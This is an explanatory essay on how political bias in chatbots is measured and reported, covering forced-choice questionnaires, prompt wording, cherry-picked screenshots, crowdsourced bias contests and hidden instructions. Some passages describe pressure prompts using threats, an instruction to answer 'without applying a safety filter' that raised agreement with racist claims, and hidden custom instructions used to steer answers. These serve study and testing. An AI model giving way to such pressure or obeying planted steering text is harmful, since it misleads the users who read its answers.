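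The researchers collected the model's own answers and those it attributed to an average Democrat and an average Republican. They ran the questionnaire 100 times with the statements in random order and averaged the results, a more careful approach to sampling than most such studies took at the time. Across the 62 statements, the model's own answers had a correlation of 0.96 with those it attributed to the Democrat and −0.12 with those it attributed to the Republican. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means there is no such link.) The model's answers also tracked those it gave for supporters of Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. The team concluded that ChatGPT had a strong and systematic left-wing bias.

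Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that ChatGPT did not use. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, had announced that the research used "version 3.5". OpenAI did group text-davinci-003 with its GPT-3.5 models, but most readers would have taken the phrase to mean the chatbot.

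Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the prompt. It required one line per statement, with four items separated by vertical bars: the statement, the model's choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's. It also specified that the user wanted no details about how the model chose. The model never refused. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to follow formatting instructions closely, because such instructions usually come from a programmer whose software breaks if the reply takes any other form.

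They then put the 62 statements to ChatGPT without these constraints. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered only 5 directly. GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, refused 33 and answered 24. When they told the models to pick a multiple-choice option, both answered directly about 80% of the time.

These counts define refusal broadly, including replies in which the model reported the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists, or a view it described as generally accepted. A user who reads only what economists supposedly think still gets one side of the issue, so some of the 52 "refusals" may have been slanted. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that a chatbot should not express political opinions, and judged that ChatGPT fell well short of that.

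Colin Fraser raised the most damaging objection by swapping the order of the two parties in the prompt. When the Republican came first, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes his estimate that ChatGPT sided with whichever party came first 81% of the time. One plausible reason is that the model had just written its own answer and tended to repeat it in the next column. The original study's check with politically neutral questions could not have caught this problem. Democrats and Republicans would answer those questions alike, so the order of the columns would make no difference.

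Fraser's result undermines the correlations, which depend on how the model filled in the two party columns. It does less to undermine a simpler finding from the same study, that the model's own answers were left of center when scored with the Political Compass itself. That finding still needed to be tested on the real product and without forcing the model to choose an answer.

### Forced and open answers to the same test

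In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models, ten of which had forced the models to answer. They then gave the test to ten models, loosening one constraint at a time.

The researchers first showed the models the four options without telling them to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so for one of the 62 statements. Two Mistral models picked an option 71% and 76% of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 63 the model argued both sides, in 22 it argued one side, and in only 6 did it refuse to answer. Forcing a choice therefore mainly excludes balanced replies.

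Next they pressed the models to choose, with prompts that escalated from "Only answer with the label" to "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". The two GPT-3.5 models picked an option at least 80% of the time. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped doing so once the prompts included threats. GPT-4 almost never picked an option under any of these prompts, although Narayanan and Kapoor had got direct answers from it about 80% of the time. The two teams used different wording to force a choice and may have tested different versions of GPT-4.

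Small changes of wording also moved the scores. The researchers tried ten versions of the opening question on the two most compliant models. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, where negative means left and libertarian and each scale runs from −10 to 10. It gave contradictory answers across the ten versions on 23 of the 62 statements. Röttger and colleagues point out that the shift exceeds the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020, but the test's makers placed the two only about three points apart. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

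Finally, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice options with free text, asking for a blog post or a podcast comment, for example. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and Mistral did so with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. About two-thirds of the economic changes, which involved only a few statements, went from left to right, while most of the social changes went from authoritarian to libertarian. The prompt still told the models to take a clear stance, so the comparison shows how their answers change when the options are removed but the models still have to take a side.

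### How far the scores move in newer models

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, sampled prompts much as a pollster samples people. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, they drew 300 combinations of language (14 in all), instructions, answer labels, option order and other features. They read off the probabilities of the four permitted options, rather than waiting for the model to write an answer, and rescaled them to add up to one. Rescaling has exactly the same effect as deleting every other reply in the invented example.

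Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is enough to make a single score unreliable, but small compared with the lean of a model such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, whose average economic score was −2.7. Most of the larger models were left-libertarian on average across all these combinations. Only half of the smallest Gemma's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as would be expected from random answers, so its score near the centre is not evidence of moderate views. For the largest Gemma, the share was about 70%.

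The questionnaire has flaws of its own. Debevc and colleagues worked out its secret scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. A model that always ticked the first box would score zero on economics but more than four points from the centre on the social scale. Reversing the order of the options in half the runs removes this error.

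Forcing prompts can also make models agree with almost anything. One of the team's instructions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models answered in free text first, this instruction raised their agreement with a statement of racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale, and with a statement endorsing astrology by 1.2 steps. A screenshot that showed the answer without the instruction would seem to reveal something alarming about the model.

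Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. A model split 51 to 49 between two options will give the same answer every time at temperature zero, so it looks certain. A trivial change of wording can then make it give the opposite answer every time. Debevc and colleagues found this pattern, especially in the Qwen models. At low temperature, answers varied less between runs but more between prompts.

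Model rankings can be fragile too. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, on stereotypes about social groups rather than party politics, but the measurement problem is the same. When they asked for agreement with each of the 200 stereotypes in five equivalent wordings, at least one answer differed in 17.1% of cases. Some answers would have changed even without rewording. Answers varied in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests, so wording added about four percentage points.

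Changing the task mattered more for comparisons between models. Gan and colleagues put the same stereotypes into four formats modelled on well-known bias tests. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 9 changed order in at least one format. A headline that one chatbot is more biased than another may therefore hold only for the test used. Gan and colleagues also showed how to reduce error without collecting more answers. With 200 answers per model, a single prompt template gave a bias score that was off by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with the full set of templates. Spreading the answers at random across all the templates cut the error to 1.9 points.

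Free-text tests have a similar weakness, because researchers still have to write the prompts. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared two kinds of prompt on GPT 5.4 mini, across six topics. Some were templates with a slot, such as "give me a description of [X]", and others were written by Claude Opus 4.8 to imitate real users. Three other models scored each reply from −2 to 2, according to which side of the issue it favoured. For neutral requests for information about climate change, replies to the templates scored −1.63, a strong lean towards urgency, while replies to the more natural prompts scored −0.39. The text in the slot was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that climate change needs a response.

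Across all the neutral settings, the average distance from the midpoint was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with natural prompts. Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. Chalkidis reports similar results for Grok 4.3.

### One tax question in four formats

The Political Compass Test includes the statement "the rich are too highly taxed". Someone who wants to know where a chatbot stands on it could ask in several ways.

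The bluntest forced-choice prompt is "Are the rich taxed too highly? One word only." If 95 of 100 runs return "No", the user knows which answer the model usually gives when it must choose. But someone who thinks taxes on the rich are about right would also say no, so this answer alone doesn't show a left-wing position. The user also needs to ask whether the rich are taxed too lightly. A "Yes" would suggest a lean to the left, while a second "No" might come from a centrist position or from a habit of saying no.

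The four-point scale adds a rough measure of strength, and the user can compare the result with those of people who chose from the same options. But the scale still has no "about right" option, and the strength it measures may partly reflect how the options are worded. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put questions from the World Values Survey to models, reports that they consistently favoured "somewhat important" over "moderately important", and that capitalising "God" sometimes changed the spread of answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that asking a model to reason before it answers, or sampling its answers instead of taking the likeliest, also significantly changed how closely it matched human respondents.

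"Are the rich taxed too highly?" with no conditions attached is closer to what people would type. The reply might cover tax rates, the share of revenue that top earners pay, and what economists dispute. It can be evidence of whether the model takes a side when it isn't told to, but it is hard to score. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort free-text replies into agreement, disagreement and neither, and it almost always matched human readers, but those replies came from models that had been told to take a stance. In Chalkidis's test, the three scoring models agreed less often about replies to the natural prompts, probably because those replies hedged more.

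A request to write a newspaper column arguing that the rich are too highly taxed mainly tests obedience, because the user has chosen the column's position. It becomes informative when the result is compared with a column written for the other side. Chalkidis's figures for GPT 5.4 mini allow this comparison on immigration. With the natural prompts, the model's texts for users who favoured more immigration scored 1.82 out of 2 towards their side, while its texts for users who favoured less scored only 0.85 towards theirs. Either text alone would have looked like simple compliance, but together they show that the model advocated with much more commitment for more immigration than for less.

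### Does a shifting answer mean there is no view?

If a model's answer depends on the format of the question, a forced choice may measure only the effect of that format. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes a version of this argument. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 84 unfinished sentences such as "Abortion access in America should be...". Before Meta trained the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, it completed them in partisan voices from both sides. After that training, it completed every political one with a neutral description or a list of perspectives. Tam concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact. A model that has to agree or disagree can't give a neutral answer, and its defaults may just happen to match the answers that the questionnaire codes as progressive.

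Defenders of questionnaires reply that an artefact should not produce the same lean on different tests. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies its use of the Political Compass Test with an earlier finding by David Rozado that models lean in the same direction on many political tests. Törnberg and Schimmel likewise found that all six of their models leaned left on the Political Compass Test, on a Pew questionnaire that sorts Americans into political types, and on 1,540 items from Pew's opinion surveys.

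This is good evidence against the idea that one badly written questionnaire produced the lean. It is weaker evidence against Tam, because all of these tests are multiple choice. When Törnberg and Schimmel's models guessed that a researcher was asking, they often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. If that format suggests an asker who wants left-leaning answers, it will skew the results of all three questionnaires in the same direction.

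The reply therefore holds only if the lean survives a real change of format, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Debevc and colleagues let models write an answer before choosing a box, the scores moved slightly further left, and when Qwen also reasoned first, they moved by nearly two points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so the sizes of these shifts are rough, but the lean clearly didn't vanish. Röttger and colleagues found that two older models moved right on economics when they answered in free text. On Chalkidis's natural neutral prompts, GPT 5.4 mini had almost no lean on immigration and a modest one on climate change. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025) examined generated text and images and found that the size and direction of ChatGPT's skew depended on the theme.

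Tam's argument also proves less than it seems to. A default that appears only under pressure is still a fact about the model, and it matters whenever someone applies that pressure. A firm that uses a chatbot to label thousands of comments as acceptable or unacceptable forces it to choose each time. People's survey answers also change with the wording, and we don't usually conclude that they have no opinions, although Röttger and colleagues judge the instability in models to be much more extreme. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) proposes a useful control, rewording factual questions in the same ways. If a model's answers on tax vary no more than its answers on chemistry, we can infer little about its politics from that variation.

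The direction of the political lean in forced tests is fairly well established for many models, but its size isn't, and neither finding necessarily holds in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which name the setting they apply to. Their data support the claim that a version of GPT-3.5, when forced to pick an answer in January 2024, scored as left-libertarian under all ten wordings they tried. The broader claim that "ChatGPT is left-wing" would need evidence from how people actually use it.

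## What can one answer show when it was picked from many?

Röttger and colleagues reported GPT-3.5's scores under all ten wordings they tried, so readers can see how much the answers changed with the wording. Someone who posts a screenshot usually shows one answer, and nobody else knows how many came before it. How much that matters depends on how often the chatbot gives such answers and how many times it was asked.

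### One run and twenty runs

If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing a slanted answer on each run, by whatever standard the user has in mind, someone who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong. But the chance of 20 acceptable answers in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so someone who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one slanted answer. With 50 tries, the chance is about 92%. Chatbot apps usually have a button for regenerating an answer, so 20 tries take a few minutes.

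People who see a screenshot have to estimate *p*, the chance that the chatbot gives a slanted answer, from the result. Suppose a user asked once, would have posted the answer whatever it was, and got a slanted one. The usual 95% interval excludes values of *p* that would make a result this extreme less than 2.5% likely. With one slanted answer in one run, that excludes only values below 2.5%, so the chatbot could give such an answer anywhere from one time in 40 to every time.

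Failing to reproduce the answer is also weak evidence. If it doesn't appear in 20 runs, the chatbot could still give it about 14% of the time, because a chatbot with that rate would go 20 runs without giving it about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without the answer. A company that tries a viral prompt a few times, sees nothing wrong and calls the screenshot a fluke may well be mistaken.

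These figures assume independent runs, each in a new conversation on the same version of the product, with memory off. Regenerating the last reply of a long argument 20 times gives 20 replies to that argument, which may have a very different *p* from the plain question.

### When thousands of people ask

Viral screenshots rarely come from someone who asked once and promised to publish whatever the answer was. Suppose 10,000 people each submit the same prompt once, and everyone who gets a slanted answer posts it. If the probability *p* of a slanted answer is 0.1%, about ten people will get one, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. If *p* is 30%, about 3,000 people will get one. In both cases, someone will almost certainly post a screenshot of a slanted answer.

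The likelihood ratio measures how well evidence separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is. For the user who asked once and would have published anything, a slanted answer is 300 times as likely if *p* is 30% as if it is 0.1%. For the crowd of 10,000, getting at least one screenshot is only 1.00005 times as likely at the higher rate, so even an identical screenshot is almost no help in deciding which rate is right.

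A screenshot of one biased answer is strong evidence that such answers are not extremely rare. If the chatbot gave one in a million responses like it, 10,000 people who asked once each would have only a 1% chance of seeing even one. A low rate can also be serious. If a chatbot with millions of users told one in a thousand of them that a massacre was justified, its maker would have to fix it, even if all the other answers were good.

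Reporting the number of tries restores much of the evidential value lost by picking one answer. One slanted answer in 20 runs gives a 95% interval for *p*, the chance of a slanted answer, of about 0.1% to 25%, while 15 in 20 gives 51% to 91%. Readers also need to see all the answers, because the count depends on someone's judgement of what is slanted. If one answer in 20 favours the left, it also matters whether another favours the right.

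The prompt also has to be fixed before the counting starts. Someone who tries 20 different prompts once each, with a 5% chance of a slanted answer on each, again has a 64% chance of getting at least one. They can then truthfully write "I asked this once, and look what it said". A tester can easily avoid this problem by experimenting freely to find a prompt, then running it 20 more times and counting only the new answers.

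Independent testers can do the same job, as Snopes and AllSides did with the Trump and Biden poems. Other people had already chosen the prompt, so the first users' luck or persistence could not affect the new results.

### Runs, prompts, chatbots and audiences

Repeating a prompt until the chatbot gives the wanted answer is selection over runs. This is the easiest kind of selection to expose, because anyone can repeat the prompt and see that most answers differ from the published one.

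Rerunning the published prompts may not reveal that they were selected from a larger set. A chatbot might lean left on 10 issues out of 100, lean right on another 10 and be balanced on the rest. A conservative critic could publish the first ten, with 20 slanted answers out of 20 on each, and others who tried the same prompts would get similar results. This would show that the chatbot leans left on those ten issues, but not that it leans left overall, since a progressive critic could do the same with the ten on which it leans right.

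When several chatbots answer the same question, one may differ from the rest by chance alone. Suppose six chatbots all have the same probability *q* of answering "No", and each answers once. The chance that exactly one says "No" is 6*q*(1 − *q*)⁵, which reaches 40% when *q* is one in six. So a headline about the only chatbot to say "No" could appear quite often even if all six were equally likely to say it.

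Audiences can also select, even when everyone who posts is scrupulous. If a thousand people post whatever answer they got, their followers will share the ones that outrage or delight them rather than the dull ones.

### A contest to find biased answers

In autumn 2023, Pennsylvania State University held a contest called the Bias-a-thon, with cash prizes for prompts that drew biased answers from AI tools. Entrants submitted a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. The contest drew 52 people and 75 valid entries, more than three-quarters of which showed answers from ChatGPT. All four kinds of selection happened again, this time openly, since entrants could try as many prompts, runs and tools as they liked, and votes from the university community helped decide the winners.

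Some entries relied on forced choices. Penn State's *Competition helps expose demographic and cultural biases in generative AI tools* reports that the top prize of $1,000 went to Mukund Srinath, a doctoral student. For example, Srinath had GPT-3.5 pick which of two people was more likely trustworthy, given a single fact such as their height or complexion. Another entrant made a model choose between a 20-year-old and a 67-year-old for a data analysis job, and later described wanting an "environment where it can't equivocate".

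Nargess Tahmasbi's entry was better evidence because it included a comparison and a count. Tahmasbi asked Midjourney, an image generator, for pictures of academics winning awards and of computer scientists winning awards. The four pictures of computer scientists showed 27 people, only one of them a woman, while the academics were a little more varied. Four pictures is a small sample, but readers can see all of them.

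Guo, Venkit and colleagues re-tested the entries in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (2025). The team, which included Srinath and another prize winner, recognised that a single screenshot might reflect noise. They dropped nine entries, mainly for low quality, and ran the other 66 on nine models: three versions of Llama, two each of Qwen and Gemma, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. By their criterion, 53 of the 66 entries (80%) were reproducible.

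This result for a collection of hand-picked screenshots is less impressive than it sounds, because an entry passed if it worked on any one of the nine models. In Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, Guo describes reproducible prompts as ones that "yielded similar responses across LLMs", which is a much stricter standard.

The 31 prompts that asked for open text each needed only one biased answer to pass. The plan was to run each prompt 20 times per model, using ten temperature settings and two orders of the answer options. Open prompts have no options to reorder, so they may have had only ten runs per model, or 90 in all. Even with 90 runs, a prompt that drew a biased answer 1% of the time would have a 60% chance of passing.

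The definition of bias made it even easier for an entry to count as reproduced. One entry asked for a scenario in which someone harasses an engineer at work, and the researchers had a model judge whether each story assumed that the engineer was male. If the tested model had made exactly half its engineers women, it would have shown no bias in the ordinary sense, but the entry would still have counted as reproduced.

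The researchers rewrote the other 35 prompts as puzzles with two options. In one, a doctor yells at a nurse "because he was late", and the model has to say who was late. The entrant had only asked the question. The researchers also told the model that it was a character in a game, that it must reply "Option 1" or "Option 2", and that it would lose if it answered anything else. This gave them thousands of answers that a program could count, and they swapped the order of the options in case the model tended to pick the first. But the new format left no way to reply that the sentence is ambiguous, so the re-test did not quite repeat the entrant's test.

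A puzzle passed if one model chose the same option in more than 70% of its runs. With 20 runs, a model picking between the two options at random would do this about 4% of the time. If nine models all picked at random, there would be a 32% chance that at least one would do it. The score also didn't depend on which option the model preferred. The puzzle would have passed whether a model always said the nurse was late or always said the doctor was, although the entry's complaint was that ChatGPT assumes doctors are men.

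A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is unbiased. Guo and colleagues scored each model by the average gap between the shares of its two answers, and concluded from the Llama models' low scores that they were less susceptible to bias. Llama 2 scored 0.01, but choosing by coin flip would give about 0.18, because 20 flips rarely split evenly. A score so far below 0.18 suggests that Llama 2 either kept choosing the same position on the list, which cancels out when the order changes, or gave no valid answer.

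The averages for the open prompts are more informative than the headline figure of 53. Depending on the model, between 17% and 29% of answers showed the bias the entrant had pointed to. Some entries probably produced the bias nearly every time and others almost never, but on average a new answer was much less likely to show it than not.

All nine models date from July 2023 to July 2024, so they are several generations old, and we can learn little about today's chatbots from these rates. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) summarises earlier studies as finding limited bias in average conversations and more serious bias in particular domains. People looking for biased answers would naturally end up in those domains.

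### The Media Research Center's tests

The Media Research Center (MRC) has been doing something similar with politics for years. Its staff question chatbots and publish answers they consider biased against conservatives. MRC Free Speech America's index page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, shows that the questions often come from the day's news. On the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, for instance, staff reported that Gemini would not answer basic questions about the event, while ChatGPT and Grok would.

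Choosing questions from the news is reasonable for a media watchdog, since voters are asking about the same events. But the news offers many possible prompts, and readers can't tell how many others the staff tried and found not interesting enough to publish.

The set of chatbots also changes from test to test. On election day in November 2026, *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID* (Ruiz, 2026) reported asking six chatbots whether voters should have to show photo identification. A test two weeks later used seven, and others used four or two. The 40% figure for six identical chatbots is relevant to the photo ID story. Taken at face value, the result is evidence about ChatGPT and some evidence against a general left-wing lean on this issue, because the other five chatbots did not say "No".

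What counts as a fault changes too. ChatGPT was criticised for giving a definite answer. In the later test, Ruiz (2026), in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, criticised Claude for not saying which of two campaign tactics was dirtier. The tactics were a Democrat endorsing a Republican and Democrats reportedly recruiting a candidate with the same name as a Republican senator. Either complaint might be fair, but allowing both makes it much easier to find an answer to criticise. If each of seven chatbots has a 30% chance of giving an answer that someone could fault as too partisan, too evasive or badly sourced, the chance of at least one such answer is 92%.

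A similar problem affects a test that Fox News reported during the 2026 Senate race in Maine. Chatbots were asked, "What are the latest major developments involving Graham Platner?" Platner was the Democratic candidate, and Fox judged the answers largely by whether they covered offensive Reddit posts of his that it had just reported. By that measure, Grok did well and three others "largely ignored the controversy", although ChatGPT had listed Platner's old Reddit posts as its fourth point. Someone who read the answers first and then decided what they should have included could find an omission in almost any of them.

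The MRC's method notes are better than most. For tests in June 2025, July 2025 and February 2026, they give the dates, prompt wording and product names, so other people can repeat the tests. But the notes for all three tests omit how many times the staff ran each prompt.

In September 2026, ChatGPT rated Trump nine out of ten as a threat to democracy. Its stated reason for not giving a ten, quoted in *AI, ChatGPT, And Its Anti-Trump Propaganda* (Lord, 2026), was that American institutions had constrained him. *ChatGPT Says Trump Is Greatest Threat to Democracy Since Hitler* (Pariseau, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that this "shouldn't happen" but did not deny the finding. OpenAI could have written the same reply about an answer that ChatGPT gives half the time or once in a thousand runs, so a count of how often it gave this one would have been useful.

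### How the antisemitism ranking spread

The MRC's most influential test was the basis for the Missouri attorney general's letters. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that on 23 June 2025 its staff asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Copilot refused to rank anyone.

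The MRC published all six results, but other people changed them in the retelling. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* lists Copilot among the chatbots that gave "deeply misleading answers" and omits Grok and DeepSeek. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) said that most of the platforms had ranked Trump last, when half had. Strom, a critic of the test, overstated the result further in *How NOT to test AI models*, writing that the chatbots "all ranked Trump in last place".

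Bailey sent his letters to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that Musk's xAI had not received one, although Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler". This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, since the attorney general had said he was worried about antisemitism. But Platformer also picked a striking answer, and readers need to know how often Grok gave it, just as they do for the answers Bailey picked.

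Strom's main objection was that submitting one prompt once to each of several models is a poor test, so Strom asked a developer, Bob Matsuoka, to design a better one. Matsuoka ran hundreds of variations, using four styles of question, three ways of identifying the presidents (by surname alone, with party, or with party and years in office) and repeated trials of each. Claude 4 Sonnet, which the MRC had not tested, refused the original prompt but produced a ranking when Matsuoka supplied historical records and criteria.

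Trump came last or next to last on every model except Grok 3, which ranked him first. Strom rightly presents the MRC's method as an example of how not to test chatbots, but the better test largely supported the MRC's result. A conclusion can be true even if the evidence for it was badly chosen, and here the low ranking seems to have been a real tendency of several models.

A low ranking that recurs when the prompt is repeated shows a tendency on only that question. The ranking could reflect slanted sources, a fair reading of the record or some of both, and repeating the prompt can't distinguish between these explanations. The MRC argues that the chatbots gave too little weight to Trump's moving the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords. Assessing that argument would require deciding what the ranking ought to measure, which the prompt left to each model.

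### Is the pattern consistent?

The MRC's best reply is that it doesn't rely on any single test. MRC Free Speech America lists many findings and writes of "consistent and severe bias." By this reasoning, if dozens of tests point the same way, they surely can't all be flukes.

Answers picked from many can mislead even when they aren't flukes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conservative group's staff try 200 prompts a year on each of six chatbots, and that the chatbots have no overall lean but give a left-slanted answer 5% of the time and a right-slanted answer 5% of the time. The staff would collect 60 genuine left-slanted answers, enough for more than one story a week. A progressive group doing the same would collect 60 right-slanted ones. Each group would have a long, consistent record, but the number of stories would mostly reflect how many prompts its staff had tried.

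The tests also overlap. Many of them are about Trump, so if a chatbot tends to judge him harshly, five prompts about him will produce five stories about the same tendency.

One of the findings comes from repeated tests. In December 2025, MRC staff asked ChatGPT on four consecutive days about the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September, and it repeatedly denied that the killing had happened. Four denials in four runs would put *p* between 40% and 100%, so this was probably not bad luck. But the denials may not have been political, because a model whose training data ended before September 2025 would deny the killing unless it searched the web. The MRC says that ChatGPT was citing news reports on another story at the time, which makes the training cutoff a less complete explanation. Asking about unpolitical events from the same month would help to show whether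 politics played a part.

The group's strongest design, from July 2025, kept the prompt fixed and compared Trump with other leaders. Its staff asked seven chatbots "Answer in one word: Is [Donald Trump] a good [president]?" and then substituted 24 other leaders, from Lincoln to Stalin. NewsBusters reported mixed results. ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI said "No" about Trump, while the other four gave words like "controversial". Meta AI did not say "No" about any of the other leaders, including Stalin and Mao.

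If the chatbots had treated all 25 names alike, the chance that at least one of the seven would single out Trump in this way is at most about 10%. That's moderate evidence that Meta AI handled his name differently, and repeating the 175 questions ten times would have either greatly strengthened that evidence or eliminated it. In the same test, Grok did not call any left-of-centre world leader "good". The MRC's article described this as Grok standing apart from its competitors, but by the standard the article applied to Meta AI, this result also counts as bias.

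The MRC also cites outside research. MRC Free Speech America (2025) describes a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, in which five chatbots rated 26 think tanks on 12 criteria and consistently rated the left-of-centre ones higher. A fixed list and fixed criteria leave much less room to pick out striking answers, so this study is better evidence of a pattern than a dozen separate stories about the news.

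In October 2025 OpenAI reported that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. MRC Free Speech America (2025) replied that its own recent tests had found plenty of biased answers, using prompts that were "entirely neutral". One of these prompts was neutral in tone but ruled out the answer "both", because it told ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that autumn's government shutdown, then explain.

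ChatGPT blamed the Republicans, and it also blamed them for the 2013 shutdown. The MRC found this paradoxical because Republicans were the majority in one case and, as it put it, the minority in the other, although they controlled the House in 2013. Comparing two shutdowns was a good idea, but adding the January 2018 shutdown, when Senate Democrats withheld their votes over immigration, would have better tested whether ChatGPT always blames the same party.

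Both sides could be right about the numbers, because they are counting different things. Most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 were political (another invented figure), a bias rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean a rate of 2% on political ones, and the rate on a particular question about a shutdown could be close to 100%. OpenAI's figure includes a vast number of responses about recipes and spreadsheets, where political bias could hardly appear, while the MRC's stories concentrate on the questions where it is most likely to appear. Neither figure gives the rate for ordinary political questions, which someone who asks ChatGPT about politics now and then would want to know.

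## What does a transcript leave out, and can others repeat it?

Counting a chatbot's answers is useful only if testers send it the same input as the person who posted the screenshot, and a screenshot rarely shows all of that input. An earlier message outside the picture may have told the chatbot to play a character. ChatGPT users can also write custom instructions in the settings, which apply to all chats, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Someone who writes "always defend the most radical position" there can ask a plain question, get a startling answer, and post the exchange without the instruction. The screenshot also doesn't show the system prompt or any memories from earlier chats.

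Users may not know some of the missing facts themselves. Many screenshots show no date and identify the model only by a brand name that covers several models. Location can also matter. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, notes that models often have access to a user's full name and general location even when memory is off.

The date matters even if the model stays the same, because a chatbot with web search draws on whatever is online at the time. Two genuine screenshots taken hours apart could therefore disagree. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about viral claims just before it published its articles, and again afterwards. Most of the models first treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but all of those got it right after the article came out.

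People who retell a transcript often leave out even the visible prompt. In March 2023 a Twitter user posted screenshots in which ChatGPT apparently wrote that the US had backed a coup in Ukraine in 2014. The user had asked for a short essay on how the United States had been involved in coups throughout history. Maitland (2023), in *Russian State Media Uses AI Chatbot Screenshots to Advance False Claims*, found that the Russian state outlet RT cited the posts as evidence within hours. Another site ran the headline "ChatGPT Admits The USA 'Overthrew' Ukraine In 2014", which gave no indication that the user had asked for examples of US involvement in coups.

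### What a link or a recording can settle

A user can fake a screenshot in about a minute by changing the words on a page in any web browser before taking the picture. Documented fakes are less common than accusations of fakery, but one appeared in June 2024, when an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a program running on GPT-4o. The message contained an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration on Twitter, and it seemed to show that the account was a Russian troll whose owner had run out of credit.

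OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that its models could not have produced the message and that somebody had probably written it by hand. The code snippet was not valid in the format it imitated, and it got the model's name wrong. OpenAI had an interest in the matter, but outsiders could check both errors. The post got three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI also found that its models had written earlier posts by the same account, mostly under instructions to be argumentative, and that the person behind it was probably in the United States.

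A shared link that leads to the company's own site rules out this kind of forgery, but it establishes only the occurrence claim. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can cover a single response instead of the whole conversation, in which case readers learn no more about earlier turns than they would from a screenshot. A link from a personal account also leaves out messages sent after it was shared. If a follow-up question then makes ChatGPT withdraw its answer, readers see only the original answer. The person who made the link can delete it at any time, so anyone relying on it should save a copy.

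People who open a shared ChatGPT link can't see the user's custom instructions. Shared Claude chats leave out attached files, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. A user could attach a document that tells Claude to write as a militant atheist, ask it whether religion does harm, and share a genuine link that doesn't include the document.

A screen recording can show the user opening a new chat, typing the question and waiting for the answer, which makes hidden earlier turns unlikely. But even an unedited video can mislead. *Chemtrails are not real, no matter what Alexa says* (Curet, 2022) reports Amazon's explanation for some Alexa videos that nobody could reproduce, which is that customers can record and schedule replies that play only on their own device. Users can do much the same with ChatGPT's custom instructions. Spending about ten more seconds to start the recording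 on the settings page, with memory off, the instructions blank and the model's name visible, would resolve most of these doubts.

### Memory and the Princeton audit

Outsiders who copy a prompt still lack the original user's chat history. The Princeton researchers avoided this problem by running their test inside users' own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of political questions. Some were about the candidates' positions, the effects of tariffs or local election news. Others named the issue the user cared about most and asked who to vote for.

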